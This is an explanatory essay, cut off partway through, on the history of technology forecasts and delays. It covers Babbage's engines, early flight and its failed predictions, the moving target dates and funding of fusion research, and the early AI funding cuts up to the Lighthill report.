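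After Babbage died in 1871, almost nobody worked on his goal for about thirty years, and the few who then took it up worked alone. Flight also had some quiet decades, but its experimenters usually knew what earlier ones had tried and built on it.

### What Babbage designed

Babbage's first machine, the Difference Engine, was designed only to calculate mathematical tables. Navigators and astronomers depended on such tables, and the people who calculated them by hand made mistakes. The engine used only addition. The squares 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16, for example, are 1, 3, 5 and 7 apart, and each gap is 2 more than the last. A machine that stores 16 and 7 can add 2 to 7 to get the next gap, 9, then add 9 to 16 to get the next square, 25. The method works for any polynomial, and polynomials can closely approximate logarithms and trigonometric functions.

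The British government began paying for the engine in 1823 and eventually spent about £17,000. Work stopped in 1833 after Babbage quarrelled with his engineer, Joseph Clement. Babbage then thought of a much better machine and told ministers about it, which gave them a reason to doubt the old one was worth finishing. The Astronomer Royal, George Airy, advised that the engine was worthless, and in 1842 Robert Peel's government withdrew because of the cost.

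The better machine was the Analytical Engine. One part would store numbers and another would do arithmetic on them, following instructions on punched cards like those that controlled Jacquard looms. It could repeat a series of steps and select the next one based on a result it had just calculated, which programmers now call conditional branching. Given enough storage, a machine with these abilities can do any calculation that someone can write out as a list of steps. The engine was therefore general-purpose, and an operator could give it a new job by changing only the cards. Ada Lovelace, who published an account of it in 1843, thought it might compose music.

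According to *From Analytical Engine to Electronic Digital Computer* (Randell, 1982), Babbage worked out nearly all of this within a few years. He hoped to store thousands of numbers at a time when nobody could yet buy a reliable desk calculator. No government paid for the new engine, and he had built only a small part of it when he died.

In 1991 the Science Museum in London finished the calculating section of a later Difference Engine, following Babbage's drawings and working to a precision that his contemporaries could have achieved, and it worked. This suggests that money and management were larger obstacles to building the Difference Engine than Victorian metalworking was. It doesn't prove that anyone could have built the Analytical Engine, which was far more complicated.

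### Thirty years with almost no work

In 1864 Babbage wrote that "half a century may probably elapse" before anyone without his notes and drawings would attempt "so unpromising a task". He was predicting when someone would try again, not when they would succeed, and he was nearly right. The next complete design appeared 45 years later.

Its author was Percy Ludgate, a Dublin accountant who worked on it in his spare time. In 1909 he published a description of a machine that would hold 192 numbers of 20 digits each, take its instructions from a perforated tape and multiply two 20-digit numbers in about six seconds. It would have filled only about eight cubic feet. Ludgate learned of Babbage at some point during the work, but much of his design was original. He never tried to build the machine, and his drawings disappeared after his death in 1922. Coghlan, Buelow and Randell (2024), in *Pre-1971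 Known References to and Possible Dissemination of Ludgate's 1909 paper*, count only two published mechanical designs for a programmable computer from well before the electronic era, Babbage's and Ludgate's.

Leonardo Torres Quevedo, a famous Spanish engineer, came closer. He had already built a machine that played a simple chess ending, king and rook against king. In 1913 he took Babbage's engine as a challenge and published a design that used electrical parts and included conditional branching. The machine would calculate *a* × (*y* − *z*)² for a series of values. In 1920 he showed an audience in Paris a working calculator that took typed commands and printed the answers, but he had no plans to sell it.

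Randell thinks Torres could have built a general-purpose computer more than twenty years before anyone did, if he had had the money, the motivation and a practical need for one. This may be a little generous, since a full computer has to keep many more parts working together than a calculator does. But the Harvard Mark I, which the physicist Howard Aiken and IBM completed in 1944, also used electromechanical parts, and nothing in it depended on a recent scientific discovery. If Randell is right, lack of demand, a "motivational defeater" in David Chalmers's terms, accounts for roughly the last fifth of the wait.

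Demand was weak partly because people who needed calculations had cheaper ways to get them. By the 1890s they could buy desk calculators, and governments and businesses were starting to use punched-card machines to count and sort records. These narrower machines drew effort away from the general one, but they also led to improvements in the technologies it would be built from. IBM, which eventually built the Mark I, made its money from punched cards.

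### Inherited or reinvented

Randell shows that Ludgate, Torres and the American engineer Vannevar Bush all knew of Babbage's Analytical Engine, which disproves historians' earlier assumption that the world had completely forgotten Babbage until after others had built computers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Modern History of Computing* also says that his idea was "never forgotten", especially at Cambridge. Although people remembered the goal, they did almost nothing to pursue it for decades.

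Those who built or designed the first successful machines knew varying amounts about him.

| Builder | Work | What he knew of Babbage at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Konrad Zuse | Z3, a program-controlled machine, 1941 | Nothing, by his own account |
| Howard Aiken | Harvard Mark I, begun 1937, finished 1944 | He cited Babbage in his proposal |
| Vannevar Bush | Rapid Arithmetical Machine, begun about 1937, never finished | He cited Babbage in a 1936 lecture |
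| Alan Turing | Theory of a universal machine, 1936 | His paper does not mention Babbage |

Aiken and Bush took Babbage's goal more than his design. The Analytical Engine had conditional branching, but the Mark I originally lacked it and Bush seems not to have planned for it. If they had studied the engine closely, they would probably have kept this feature, which was one of its best.

Turing reached the idea by another route, while working on a problem in mathematical logic. He imagined a single machine that could do the work of any other if given the right instructions. He had already published this theory when he went to work at Bletchley Park, the British wartime codebreaking centre, where people sometimes discussed the Analytical Engine at meals.

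The ambition to build a computer was partly inherited from Babbage, but it did not have to be. Zuse, a civil engineer tired of repetitive calculations, started from scratch and built a working program-controlled machine in about five years. If Babbage's work had been lost in 1900, the computer would probably have arrived at about the same time.

Electronics and the Second World War ended the wait. Valves, the glass tubes then used in radios, could switch thousands of times faster than gears or relays, and armies would pay for speed. British codebreakers had their first Colossus, an electronic machine built for one purpose, about two years before a team in Pennsylvania completed ENIAC for the US Army in late 1945. ENIAC could do many kinds of calculation. In 1948 a small machine in Manchester became the first electronic computer to run a program from its own memory. Randell's *On Alan Turing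 and the Origins of Digital Computers* traces several of Britain's post-war computers back to the wartime codebreaking machines.

The war also stopped at least one promising project. Bush's team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had led the world in electronic computing in 1939, but its work ended in early 1942 when its engineer was moved to the atomic bomb project. Tommy Flowers, the chief designer of Colossus, later read the MIT documents and had hardly any doubt that the team would have produced something like ENIAC. The loss delayed the field only a little, because several groups were by then working on the same problem, whereas Babbage had been the only one in 1842.

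### How flight passed from hand to hand

Most early designers of flying machines copied birds, whose wings both hold them up and drive them forward. Cayley separated the two jobs, using a fixed wing for lift and something else for propulsion. In a three-part paper that began to appear in 1809, he defined the problem as making a surface carry a weight by using power against the resistance of the air. He also knew that the steam engines of his day were too heavy for flight.

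After Cayley, few people worked on winged flight until the 1840s. Then John Stringfellow built steam-powered models in England, and in the 1870s Alphonse Pénaud made small flying toys in France powered by twisted rubber. In Germany, Otto Lilienthal made about 2,000 glides in the 1890s and published his measurements of lift before a crash killed him in 1896.

Octave Chanute, a railway engineer in Chicago, collected this work in a history he published in 1894. He divided the problem into ten parts, among them the engine, the wings, balance, steering and landing. He concluded that many of these already had approximate solutions, mostly found since 1889. Flight therefore looked much closer to him than to people who saw only a long list of failures.

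Wilbur and Orville Wright, who made bicycles in Dayton, Ohio, owed something to nearly all of these predecessors. As boys they had a toy helicopter of the kind Pénaud designed, but they gave up on it when larger copies flew worse. Lilienthal's death revived their interest in flight. They read Chanute's history and wrote to him, and Wilbur later paid tribute to Stringfellow, according to *The Wright Brothers*, a chapter in a history of aviation.

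Few of these people expected to get rich. The gun designer Hiram Maxim recalled that at the time of his early experiments, would-be fliers had about the same reputation as inventors of perpetual-motion machines. In a 1900 letter to Chanute, reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright*, Wilbur wrote that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible to man". He gave a good reason for this belief in a legal deposition excerpted in Smithsonian Education's *The Flight Forebears*: people treated human flight as "the standard of impossibility", yet animals with very different bodies managed to fly.

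Flight also attracted experimenters because they could make progress cheaply. A kite, a toy or a glider that stayed up a little longer was a small success in itself, while Babbage's engine could do almost nothing useful until somebody had built most of it. This difference is probably the main reason amateurs kept working on flight and left computing alone.

### What the money bought

By the 1890s two wealthy or well-connected men, Hiram Maxim and Samuel Langley, were spending heavily on flight. Maxim wrote in *Artificial and Natural Flight* (1908) that he had been interested in it since 1856, when his father raised the subject. Langley, an astronomer who ran the Smithsonian Institution in Washington, had $50,000 from the War Department as well as Smithsonian money.

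| Experimenter | Approximate cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maxim | $100,000, by the usual estimate | A huge steam-powered machine lifted off its rails in 1894 and was damaged |
| Langley | $50,000 from the War Department, plus other funds | His full-size machine fell into the Potomac on 7 October and 8 December 1903 |
| The Wright brothers | Under $1,000 in cash, or under $2,000 with their own labour | They flew four times on 17 December 1903 |

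The figures for the Wrights come from Fred Kelly's *They Wouldn't Believe the Wrights Had Flown* (1940). Kelly was their authorised biographer and relied on Orville's memory nearly four decades later, so the sums are uncertain, but an error of several hundred dollars would hardly change the comparison. The brothers paid for everything themselves. Their costs were low partly because others had already paid for much of the knowledge they used and the car industry had made light petrol engines familiar.

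Langley's money bought him a better engine, with about 52 horsepower to the Wrights' 12, but he lacked a good way to control the aircraft, and perhaps a strong enough frame. Lilienthal had steered by swinging his body, which works only for a small glider. The Wrights treated balance and steering as the main unsolved problem. They built a mechanism that twisted the wings so that one side lifted more than the other, connected it to a movable rudder in 1902, and practised on gliders before they added an engine. They also found that the available figures for lift were misleading, so they tested model wings in a home-made wind tunnel.

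Langley's failures ended his project, and a contemporary article, *The Failure of Langley's Aerodrome*, expressed more regret about the hostile newspaper comment than about the failure. Losing the best-funded American effort did not delay flight, because the Wright brothers, who succeeded nine days later, didn't need the money. Babbage had no such competitors, so when the government withdrew its support, there was nobody to take his place.

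### What people forecast before the first flight

| Date | Forecaster | View |
|---|---|---|
| 1896 | Alexander Graham Bell | One of Langley's small models had shown that mechanical flight was practicable |
| 1901 | Wilbur Wright, as he recalled it in 1908 | Not for 50 years |
| September 1901 | Simon Newcomb, astronomer | Carrying even one man would need a new metal or a new force |
| 9 October 1903 | *The New York Times* | One million to ten million years |
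| 22 October 1903 | Newcomb | Success would need a different kind of progress from invention |
| 10 December 1903 | *The New York Times* | Langley should find something more useful to do |

Bell was right, though he gave no date. The rest are famous as examples of expert error, but some deserve that reputation less than others.

The figure of millions of years was a joke. In the editorial *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*, the writer supposed that a bird might need a thousand years to evolve good flight from rudimentary wings, or ten thousand if it began without them, and then multiplied both numbers by a thousand. The whole piece makes fun of Langley's first crash, including the cork jacket his pilot wore. EAA's *365,249,931 Days Ahead of Schedule*, an article from a US association of amateur aircraft builders, calculates how far the Wrights beat the estimate, but the newspaper hadn't meant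 it as a real one. The December editorial was more serious. It advised Langley to stop wasting his time and money, according to Futility Closet's *Pie in the Sky* (2011), and the Wrights flew a week later.

Wilbur's forecast is harder to establish because every version of it is a later memory. In the best-known version, from a November 1908 speech in Paris reproduced in *Great Aviation Quotes*, he said he had told Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for 50 years. Elsewhere he remembered saying that it would not happen in their lifetime, and Orville remembered the figure as a thousand years. When Wilbur made the forecast, the brothers had just spent a disappointing summer with a glider that was harder to control than they expected, although one of its glides covered 389 feet.

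Wilbur knew as much about flight as almost anyone alive, and his forecast was wrong by nearly half a century. He seems to have judged the whole problem by his most recent setback. He kept working despite his gloom, and within months he ran the tests that solved the problem of lift. A survey in the autumn of 1901 would have recorded him as a pessimist just before he made the most important progress in the field.

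### Newcomb's argument

Newcomb deserves more attention than the newspapers because he gave reasons. Several quotations attributed to him are unreliable. The line that flight is "unpractical and insignificant, if not utterly impossible" has no known source, according to Today in Science History's *Simon Newcomb Quotes*. His genuine articles are more careful, and their main argument is based on a real law.

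Suppose an engineer doubles every dimension of a flying machine. Its weight depends on its volume and its lift on the area of its wings, so

weight: 2³ = 8 times as much

wing area: 2² = 4 times as much

If a flying machine doubles in every dimension, each square metre of wing has to hold up twice the weight. In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), Newcomb concluded that the first successful flier would be made by a watchmaker and would carry nothing heavier than an insect. He thought that lifting a man might require a sheet of metal 20 metres square and a millimetre thick that was as stiff as a board and weighed no more than a ton.

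The law is correct, but it doesn't set a maximum size. Lift also rises with the square of speed, so a machine with twice the load on each square metre of wing can stay up by flying about 1.4 times as fast (√2), if its engine is powerful enough. Engineers can also change the design as they make it bigger. The Wrights needed no new metal. Their wings had about 47 square metres of cloth on a wooden frame, and wires braced the two layers together like a bridge.

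Newcomb knew that speed helped, but he objected that a pilot who slowed down to land would fall. By then, Lilienthal had landed safely about 2,000 times. Newcomb's idea that the first flier would be insect-sized was also out of date when he published it, since Langley's model had flown over the Potomac with its own steam engine five years earlier.

He also argued that people had wanted to fly for thousands of years, and that inventors seldom solved problems with such a long record of failure. That record is a reasonable starting point for a forecast, but he went on to compare flight to squaring the circle, which mathematicians had proved impossible. The comparison was poor because many animals fly, which shows that flight is possible. He did consider birds, but replied that they don't have to carry a 150-pound passenger. That was a fair objection to relying on birds alone, but by 1901 people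 had also flown in gliders.

Newcomb became more confident after he had been proved wrong. In his article of October 1903, he conceded that his conclusion did not necessarily follow from past experience. In 1906 he reused much of the article in a book, *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, but dropped this qualification and considered it "quite clear" that inventors were on the wrong path. His strongest statement is also in the book: that the case against flying long distances with known materials and forces is about as complete as the demonstration of any physical fact. People often quote this as a forecast from before the first flight. He may have written it then, but he published it three years later.

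Newcomb also took Maxim's failure to follow up his apparently successful experiment as a sign that the difficulties were insurmountable. But inventors often stop for other reasons, such as a lack of money.

### Five years to notice

The longest of the Wright brothers' first flights lasted 59 seconds and covered 852 feet. By October 1905 they could fly 24 miles in 38 minutes. Hardly anyone paid attention, though they flew over a field beside a road and two railway lines.

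Kelly asked Dan Kumler, who had been city editor of a Dayton newspaper, why it had printed nothing when passengers came in to report what they had seen. "We just didn't believe it," Kumler said. Another Dayton editor asked Orville whether he had really flown for five minutes. Orville said they often did, and the editor decided that the flights were too routine to be news.

Most of the world did not accept that people could fly until 1908, when Wilbur Wright gave public demonstrations in France, nearly five years after the first flight. Yet flight is much easier to define than AGI, and anyone standing in the field could see it. The LEAP panel's date for AGI also depends on general agreement, so it could lag behind AGI's arrival in the same way.

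## Controlled fusion: seventy years of funding and moving dates

The United States has paid for fusion research since 1951, and other governments have also spent heavily on it, but nobody has yet built a fusion power plant. For most of that time, the promised date kept moving further away. By comparison, the British government paid for Babbage's first machine for 19 years, and the Wright brothers never had public money.

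The goal is a reactor that yields more usable energy than it consumes. Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy, as in the Sun. Most designs use two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium, at around 100 million degrees. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas of charged particles that no solid container can hold. Researchers either confine it with magnetic fields or compress a pellet of fuel so fast, usually with lasers, that it burns before it can fly apart. They measure progress by the gain:

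*Q* = fusion energy released / energy delivered to the fuel

A *Q* of 1 is called breakeven. A power plant would need a *Q* above 10, because it loses energy making electricity and running its own equipment.

### From ZETA to the tokamak

In August 1957 British physicists at Harwell switched on ZETA, then the largest fusion machine in the world. It soon gave off neutrons, a sign of fusion, and in January 1958 the laboratory announced that fusion was their probable source. Newspapers treated this as a greater achievement than Sputnik. In May the laboratory withdrew the claim, because instabilities in the plasma had produced the neutrons. Britain cancelled a larger successor in 1960, as its cost kept rising and further theoretical work suggested that it would probably fail.

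Forecasters remained hopeful. *History of Prime Movers and Future Implications* (2021) cites a 1960 report forecasting about 250 fusion plants in Europe within 20 years. According to Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy*, the physicist David Rose thought in 1968 that full-scale development could begin within five years and that fusion could reach the grid 20 to 30 years later, some time between 1993 and 2003.

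American officials set more formal targets. The dates in this table come from Rowberg's *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (2000), a history written for members of Congress. "Feasibility" means showing that the physics works, and a demonstration reactor would also produce electricity.

| Year | Source of the date | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Atomic Energy Commission | Feasibility | 1977 or 1978 |
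| 1971 | Atomic Energy Commission | Feasibility, with adequate funding | 1980 |
| 1974 | Atomic Energy Commission | Demonstration reactor | Late 1990s, instead of mid-1990s |
| 1976 | Its successor agency, ERDA | Demonstration reactor | 2005 to 2010 |
| 1980 | Act of Congress | Demonstration reactor | 2000 |
| 1984 | Department of Energy | Practical power | 2024 to 2034 |
| 1990 | Department of Energy | Commercial power | 2025 |

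The department dropped the last target in 1995 and had not replaced it by 2000.

Funding rose steeply in the 1970s and then fell. In year-2000 dollars, Congress gave magnetic fusion $123 million in 1971 and a peak of $815 million in 1977. A Soviet design called the tokamak, which holds plasma in a doughnut-shaped magnetic field, had brought rapid progress, and the oil crisis made new sources of energy seem urgent. The urgency faded after the crisis, as the Department of Energy (1985) acknowledged in a revised plan. In 1996 Congress cut the budget by more than a third, to $263 million.

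### A forecast with a price list

In July 1976 the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) published *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement*, which forecast different dates for different budgets. Most AI forecasters, by contrast, assume that funding will continue. ERDA's planners described five programmes, which they called Logics.

| Programme | Total cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars | Demonstration reactor |
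|---|---|---|
| I. Research at an arbitrary level | No total given | Possibly never |
| II. Moderately expanding | $16.2 billion | 2005 |
| III. Aggressive | $15.5 billion | 1998 |
| IV. Accelerated | $14.8 billion | 1993 |
| V. Maximum effective effort | $20.1 billion | About 1990 |

From Logic II to Logic IV, the faster programmes cost less in total because the government pays to run the laboratories for fewer years. Only the crash programme, Logic V, costs more. But the faster programmes need more money each year. Spending peaks at about $1.3 billion a year under Logic IV, compared with less than $0.9 billion under Logic II.

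Logic I later became famous through a chart known as the "fusion never" plot, but ERDA wrote only that a practical fusion power system "might never be built" if the pace of Logic I continued.

In 1980, Congress passed a law setting the goal of a demonstration reactor by 2000, but it did not provide the money. According to *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*, the government never carried out the act's provisions. Based on Rowberg's budget table, Logic III would have cost about $38 billion in year-2000 dollars between 1978 and 1998. Congress provided about $11 billion, or 29% of that.

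### Money or difficulty

Many fusion researchers think this shortfall explains the delay. Columbia Engineering's *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away* argues that for decades governments funded the work at a "sub-critical level", and that budgets followed the price of oil. The plan supports part of this argument. ERDA wanted to follow its first large tokamak with a series of bigger machines, using each to answer questions about the next. The United States started none of them, so there was no good reason to expect a demonstration reactor in 1998.

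It is harder to show that the full budget would have produced a demonstration reactor, because ERDA's dates also depended on the physics. With the Logic III budget, the planners expected a demonstration tokamak in 1995 if early results were good and in 2005 if they were disappointing. If both the physics and the engineering went badly, they intended to reassess the whole approach. People who cite the plan as proof of underfunding usually leave out that its dates depended on results as well as money.

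The 1970s provide a partial test of the effect of funding. Officials had named 1980 as a possible date for proving feasibility, given adequate funding. Congress raised the budget almost sixfold between 1971 and 1980, after adjusting for inflation, but the program still missed the date.

The first big machine, the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor, also fell short of its planners' expectations. Congress approved it in the mid-1970s and expected it to demonstrate breakeven, but it ran without ever reaching that point. The best result of that generation came in 1997 from JET, a European tokamak in England, which briefly produced 16 megawatts of fusion power at a *Q* of 0.63. No magnetic machine has reached breakeven since, according to Rafelski and Steinmetz (2026), in *Science of Nuclear Fusion*.

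ERDA estimated that the United States accounted for about a third of the world's fusion effort in 1976, and by 2000 the European and Japanese programmes were both considerably larger than the American one. The field as a whole therefore lost less than the fall in American spending suggests.

Some of the hardest engineering comes after breakeven. Rafelski and Steinmetz estimate that a plant supplying one gigawatt of electricity would burn about 160 kilograms of tritium a year. Almost none occurs naturally, and laboratories licensed to store it typically hold 10 to 100 grams. A reactor would have to make its own by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which turns into tritium and helium when neutrons hit it. Each fusion reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, which must produce about 1.05 new tritium nuclei on average to cover losses. The neutrons also carry 80% of the reaction's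 energy, which the plant must capture as heat, and they damage the materials they hit.

Rafelski has patent interests in rival methods, so the pair's conclusion that large magnetic reactors have no commercial future deserves some caution. The tritium problem is real, though. ERDA's planners listed tritium handling among 21 areas that needed development, but nobody has yet shown that a reactor can replace the tritium it burns. In 1979, Congress's auditors at the GAO also warned in *Fusion* that "formidable physics and engineering problems remain".

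ITER, the giant tokamak under construction in France, shows that a large budget does not guarantee a reliable date. Thirty-five nations share the project, which had an estimated cost of $22 billion as of 2021. *Energy Balance Within Thermonuclear Reactors* (2021) quotes a 1997 forecast that it would be running by 2010. By 2021, 24 years after that forecast, the date had slipped 25 years to 2035, though the two dates may refer to different stages of operation. The schedule now extends to 2039. Some of the delay had non-technical causes. The partners postponed the decision to build, and the United States left in 1998 and later rejoined.

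Both explanations probably account for part of the delay. Lack of money is enough to explain why no demonstration reactor existed in 2000, and a fully funded programme would surely have learned more by then. But the planners also seem to have underestimated the difficulty. Even supporters of the underfunding argument sometimes doubt the planners' cost estimates. *History of Prime Movers and Future Implications* suggests that success by about 2000 would have taken at least $30 billion a year since 1980, roughly five times the average annual cost of Logic V after inflation.

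### How the stated distance changed

*How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* (Takeda, Keeley and Managi, 2023) tests the joke that fusion is always 30 years away. It collects 45 publications from 1986 to 2022 that estimated how far off fusion was, and separates estimates for first demonstration plants from those for commercial ones.

The predicted wait would have shrunk by one year every year if forecasters had kept to a fixed date, and not at all if the joke were true. A linear fit shows it shrinking by about 0.25 years per year for demonstration plants and 0.43 for commercial ones. At the first rate, the expected date of the first demonstration plant moved about nine months later with each year that passed. Neither slope is statistically different from zero (*p* = 0.21 and 0.17), so on this test the data are consistent with the joke.

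A curve fits the data better than a straight line. This table gives Takeda and colleagues' estimates for a demonstration plant and adds the date each implies.

| Year | Stated distance | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 19.3 years | 2012 |
| 2003 | 28.3 years | 2031 |
| 2013 | 27.8 years | 2041 |
| 2023 | 17.8 years | 2041 |

For the first 20 years, the predicted wait for fusion grew or barely changed, and the implied arrival date moved back by almost three decades before that date stopped moving. Takeda and colleagues interpret the recent trend as a sign that progress is accelerating. They may be right, but several of the newest predictions are private companies' own targets.

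The data are also weaker than the decimal places make them look. About a dozen of the 45 entries are versions of the joke. One is a 2011 book written to dispel the idea that fusion is always 50 years away, which Takeda and colleagues count as a forecast of 50 years. They reason that authors who repeat a number probably share the feeling behind it. That may often be true, but it means the study partly measures mood.

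The collection begins in 1986, so it misses the early optimism. A physicist with 60 years' experience in fusion wrote in a letter to Physics Today that the promised wait for a reactor was always about as long as the research had already lasted. It grew from a decade in the early days to possibly more than 50 years now. The physicist adds that people used to make the same joke about electric rocket engines, which hundreds of spacecraft now use.

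### Ignition and the private companies

In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California became the first laboratory to get more energy out of a fusion reaction than it delivered to the target. Its lasers delivered about 2 megajoules and the fuel released about 3, a gain of roughly 1.5. Fusion Energy Timeline (2026), an anonymous website that tracks the industry, lists a gain of 4.13 for a shot in April 2025.

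These figures leave out the electricity that powers the lasers, an omission the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) criticized in a government video celebrating the result. The 2022 shot took roughly 300 megajoules from the grid, about a hundred times what the fusion released. Newer lasers would waste less, but a power plant would also have to fire them at least once a second and capture the heat. The result was still a scientific success, though it came late. In 2010 NIF's director, Ed Moses, had said the laboratory's approach could deliver "clean fusion power this decade", according to Long Now, a foundation that promotes long-term thinking.

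Private investors have since become a major source of money. *Nuclear fusion industry attracts record annual funding of $4.48bn* (Tracey, 2026) puts their total since 2021 at $14.24 billion. In the 12 months to July 2026, annual investment rose 69% to a record $4.48 billion and the first fusion company went public, as Marshall (2026) reported in *Fusion investments surge 69 percent as first company goes public*. After inflation, that is about three times what Congress gave magnetic fusion in its peak year.

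| Company | Earlier target | Target in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Helion | Breakeven by 2017 | Electricity for Microsoft by 2028 |
| TAE | A working commercial reactor between 2015 and 2020 | – |
| Lockheed | A prototype by 2019 and a commercial product by 2024 | – |
| Commonwealth Fusion Systems | – | Commercial power on the grid in the 2030s |

Manheimer (2024) reports the missed targets in *Fusion It is time to color outside the lines* and expects all of these companies to fail. TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026) reports Helion's current promise.

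Commonwealth Fusion Systems is the best-funded of the companies, with $4 billion. In July 2026 its test reactor, SPARC, was about 80% complete, but the company gave no new completion date, according to Power Magazine's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*. SPARC is meant to pass breakeven, and it uses much stronger magnets than older tokamaks, so it can be smaller.

This investment should test the underfunding argument more fairly than before. Logic III would cost about $3.5 billion a year on average in today's money. Investors provided more than that in the latest 12 months, though more than 50 companies are competing for the money and duplicating some of one another's work. If money was the main obstacle, at least one company should have a convincing demonstration plant by about 2040. If the companies have solved the confinement problem by then but still can't breed tritium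 or build walls that last, engineering will look like the larger cause of the delay.

### Why the work continued

Fusion kept its funding partly because governments also valued it for national prestige. ZETA gave Britain a brief lead over both superpowers, and under the American act of 1980, officials were to cooperate with other countries without giving up US leadership. Rivalry still matters, since China wants an industrial prototype by 2035. But prestige didn't protect the American programme from deep cuts once the oil crisis had passed.

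Weapons research provided steadier support for laser fusion. A compressed pellet burns somewhat like a tiny hydrogen bomb, so laboratories can use it to study nuclear weapons. From 1978 Congress paid for most laser fusion work through the weapons budget, and weapons research was the main reason for building NIF. The funding therefore did not depend on anyone believing that a fusion power plant would be ready by a particular date.

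Magnetic fusion had no such military sponsor, but it had large laboratories, including those at Princeton and Oak Ridge, with staff and equipment that would have been hard to replace. When the energy target became too distant to defend, researchers could present the programme as basic research. Congress stopped mentioning target dates in the late 1980s, and from 1996 it directed the programme to concentrate on plasma science. By 2000 Congress seemed satisfied with the result, even though the budget was less than a third of its peak, and the researchers had not abandoned the goal of fusion energy.

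They could also point to a number that kept improving, as AI companies can with time horizons. Nuclear News (2002) reports that the fusion power produced in laboratories rose 100-million-fold in 20 years, to more than 10 megawatts by the mid-1990s. Rowberg puts the increase over about 30 years at nearly a trillionfold. This was strong evidence that researchers were learning to control plasma, and it gave Congress a reason to continue. But it was a poor guide to when a power plant would be ready, because it did not measure the cost of electricity, the supply of tritium or how long the reactor walls would last.

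## The Lighthill report and the first loss of AI funding

AI researchers lost some of their public funding within 20 years of naming their field, whereas fusion kept its funding, though on a smaller scale, through decades of missed dates. Between 1966 and 1973, American agencies nearly stopped paying for machine translation, and Congress limited military research to projects with a clear military use. A report by the mathematician James Lighthill then turned Britain's main science funder against research on general machine intelligence.

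### What the founders promised

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. They conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They hoped for a significant advance in one summer but set no date for machines as intelligent as people. One of the foundation's directors was sceptical, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), but the foundation gave them $7,500.

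In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had helped write a program that proved theorems in logic, published several forecasts for the next ten years.

| Forecast for 1968 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | A program proved the Robbins conjecture, an old problem in algebra, in 1996, and AI proved far more important results in 2026 |
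| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs | This has not happened, though many psychologists use computer models |

In 1960 Simon went further, expecting that in much less than 25 years machines would be technically able to replace people in every role in an organisation. That deadline passed in 1985. The capability he described is close to what AI Impacts now calls full automation of labor (FAOL).

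Two forecasts by Minsky are also famous, but only one is well documented. In a 1967 textbook, he wrote that people would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. A 1970 article in Life magazine attributed a bolder forecast to him, that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it. Popular histories such as Brewminate's *The Perceptron AI promised human like machines in 1958* still repeat it without mentioning the dispute.

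### Translation and defence

IBM had helped start the field, but around 1960 an internal report opposed broad support for AI. That left researchers dependent on a few government agencies.

Machine translation was the first area to lose its funding. The Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA had funded it for about a decade when the foundation's director asked for an expert review in 1964. The resulting report, ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966), was only 34 pages long, plus appendices (Hutchins 1996). It found no prospect of useful machine translation soon and recommended work on tools for human translators.

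The research was already in decline before this report, which many accounts blame for ending it. Nelson (1967), writing in *Science* soon after the report appeared, found that the agencies had been losing confidence and cutting their spending for four or five years. The report made the cuts deeper and longer. The National Science Foundation then ignored the subject until 1985, according to *Machine Translation Resurrected* in The Scientist.

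Machine translation survived because some customers had modest needs. Peter Toma founded Systran in 1968, and the US Air Force was using its software to translate Russian by 1970. The European Commission bought a version in 1976. From 1977, a Canadian system called METEO translated weather bulletins, which have a small vocabulary and few kinds of sentence.

The restrictions on defence research affected a much larger part of AI. In the 1960s the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), gave a few laboratories generous grants with little competition and few specific goals. In 1969, as opposition to the Vietnam War grew, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which required military research to have a direct and apparent military purpose. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, describes a 1973 law that applied the restriction to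 ARPA specifically, so the pressure probably came in stages.

These laws changed the terms of the funding more than the amount. The National Research Council found that DARPA's AI money for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "cease or even diminish much", but officials asked for more reports and more tangible results.

DARPA's speech programme shows how the new approach worked. In 1971 the agency committed $3 million a year for five years to systems that could understand continuous speech. The official in charge wanted a vocabulary of 10,000 words from any speaker, but his advisers persuaded him to accept 1,000 words from a few speakers in a quiet room. A Carnegie Mellon system called HARPY came closest to this target and may have exceeded it. But the method for testing the systems had not been fully agreed in advance, and some DARPA managers decided the programme had failed. The agency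 dropped its plan for five more years of work.

### Lighthill's three categories

In 1971 Brian Flowers, the chairman of Britain's Science Research Council, asked Lighthill, an expert on fluid dynamics with no background in AI, to review the field. The council was facing more requests for AI money, and Edinburgh was pressing it for an expensive American computer, the DEC-10.

Lighthill was not entirely independent. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) uses Lighthill's papers to show that the council gave him a preliminary steer, and the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) calls it quite a strong one. Haigh goes further and writes that the council commissioned the review specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh. Lighthill also had his own reasons for scepticism, since he believed throughout his career that the best research stayed close to practical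 problems.

Lighthill spent about two months on the report, which the council published in 1973 with several replies. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) divides AI into three categories.

| Category | Aim | Lighthill's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A: advanced automation | To replace people at specific tasks, such as reading print or analysing chemicals | Respectable progress, but less than people had hoped |
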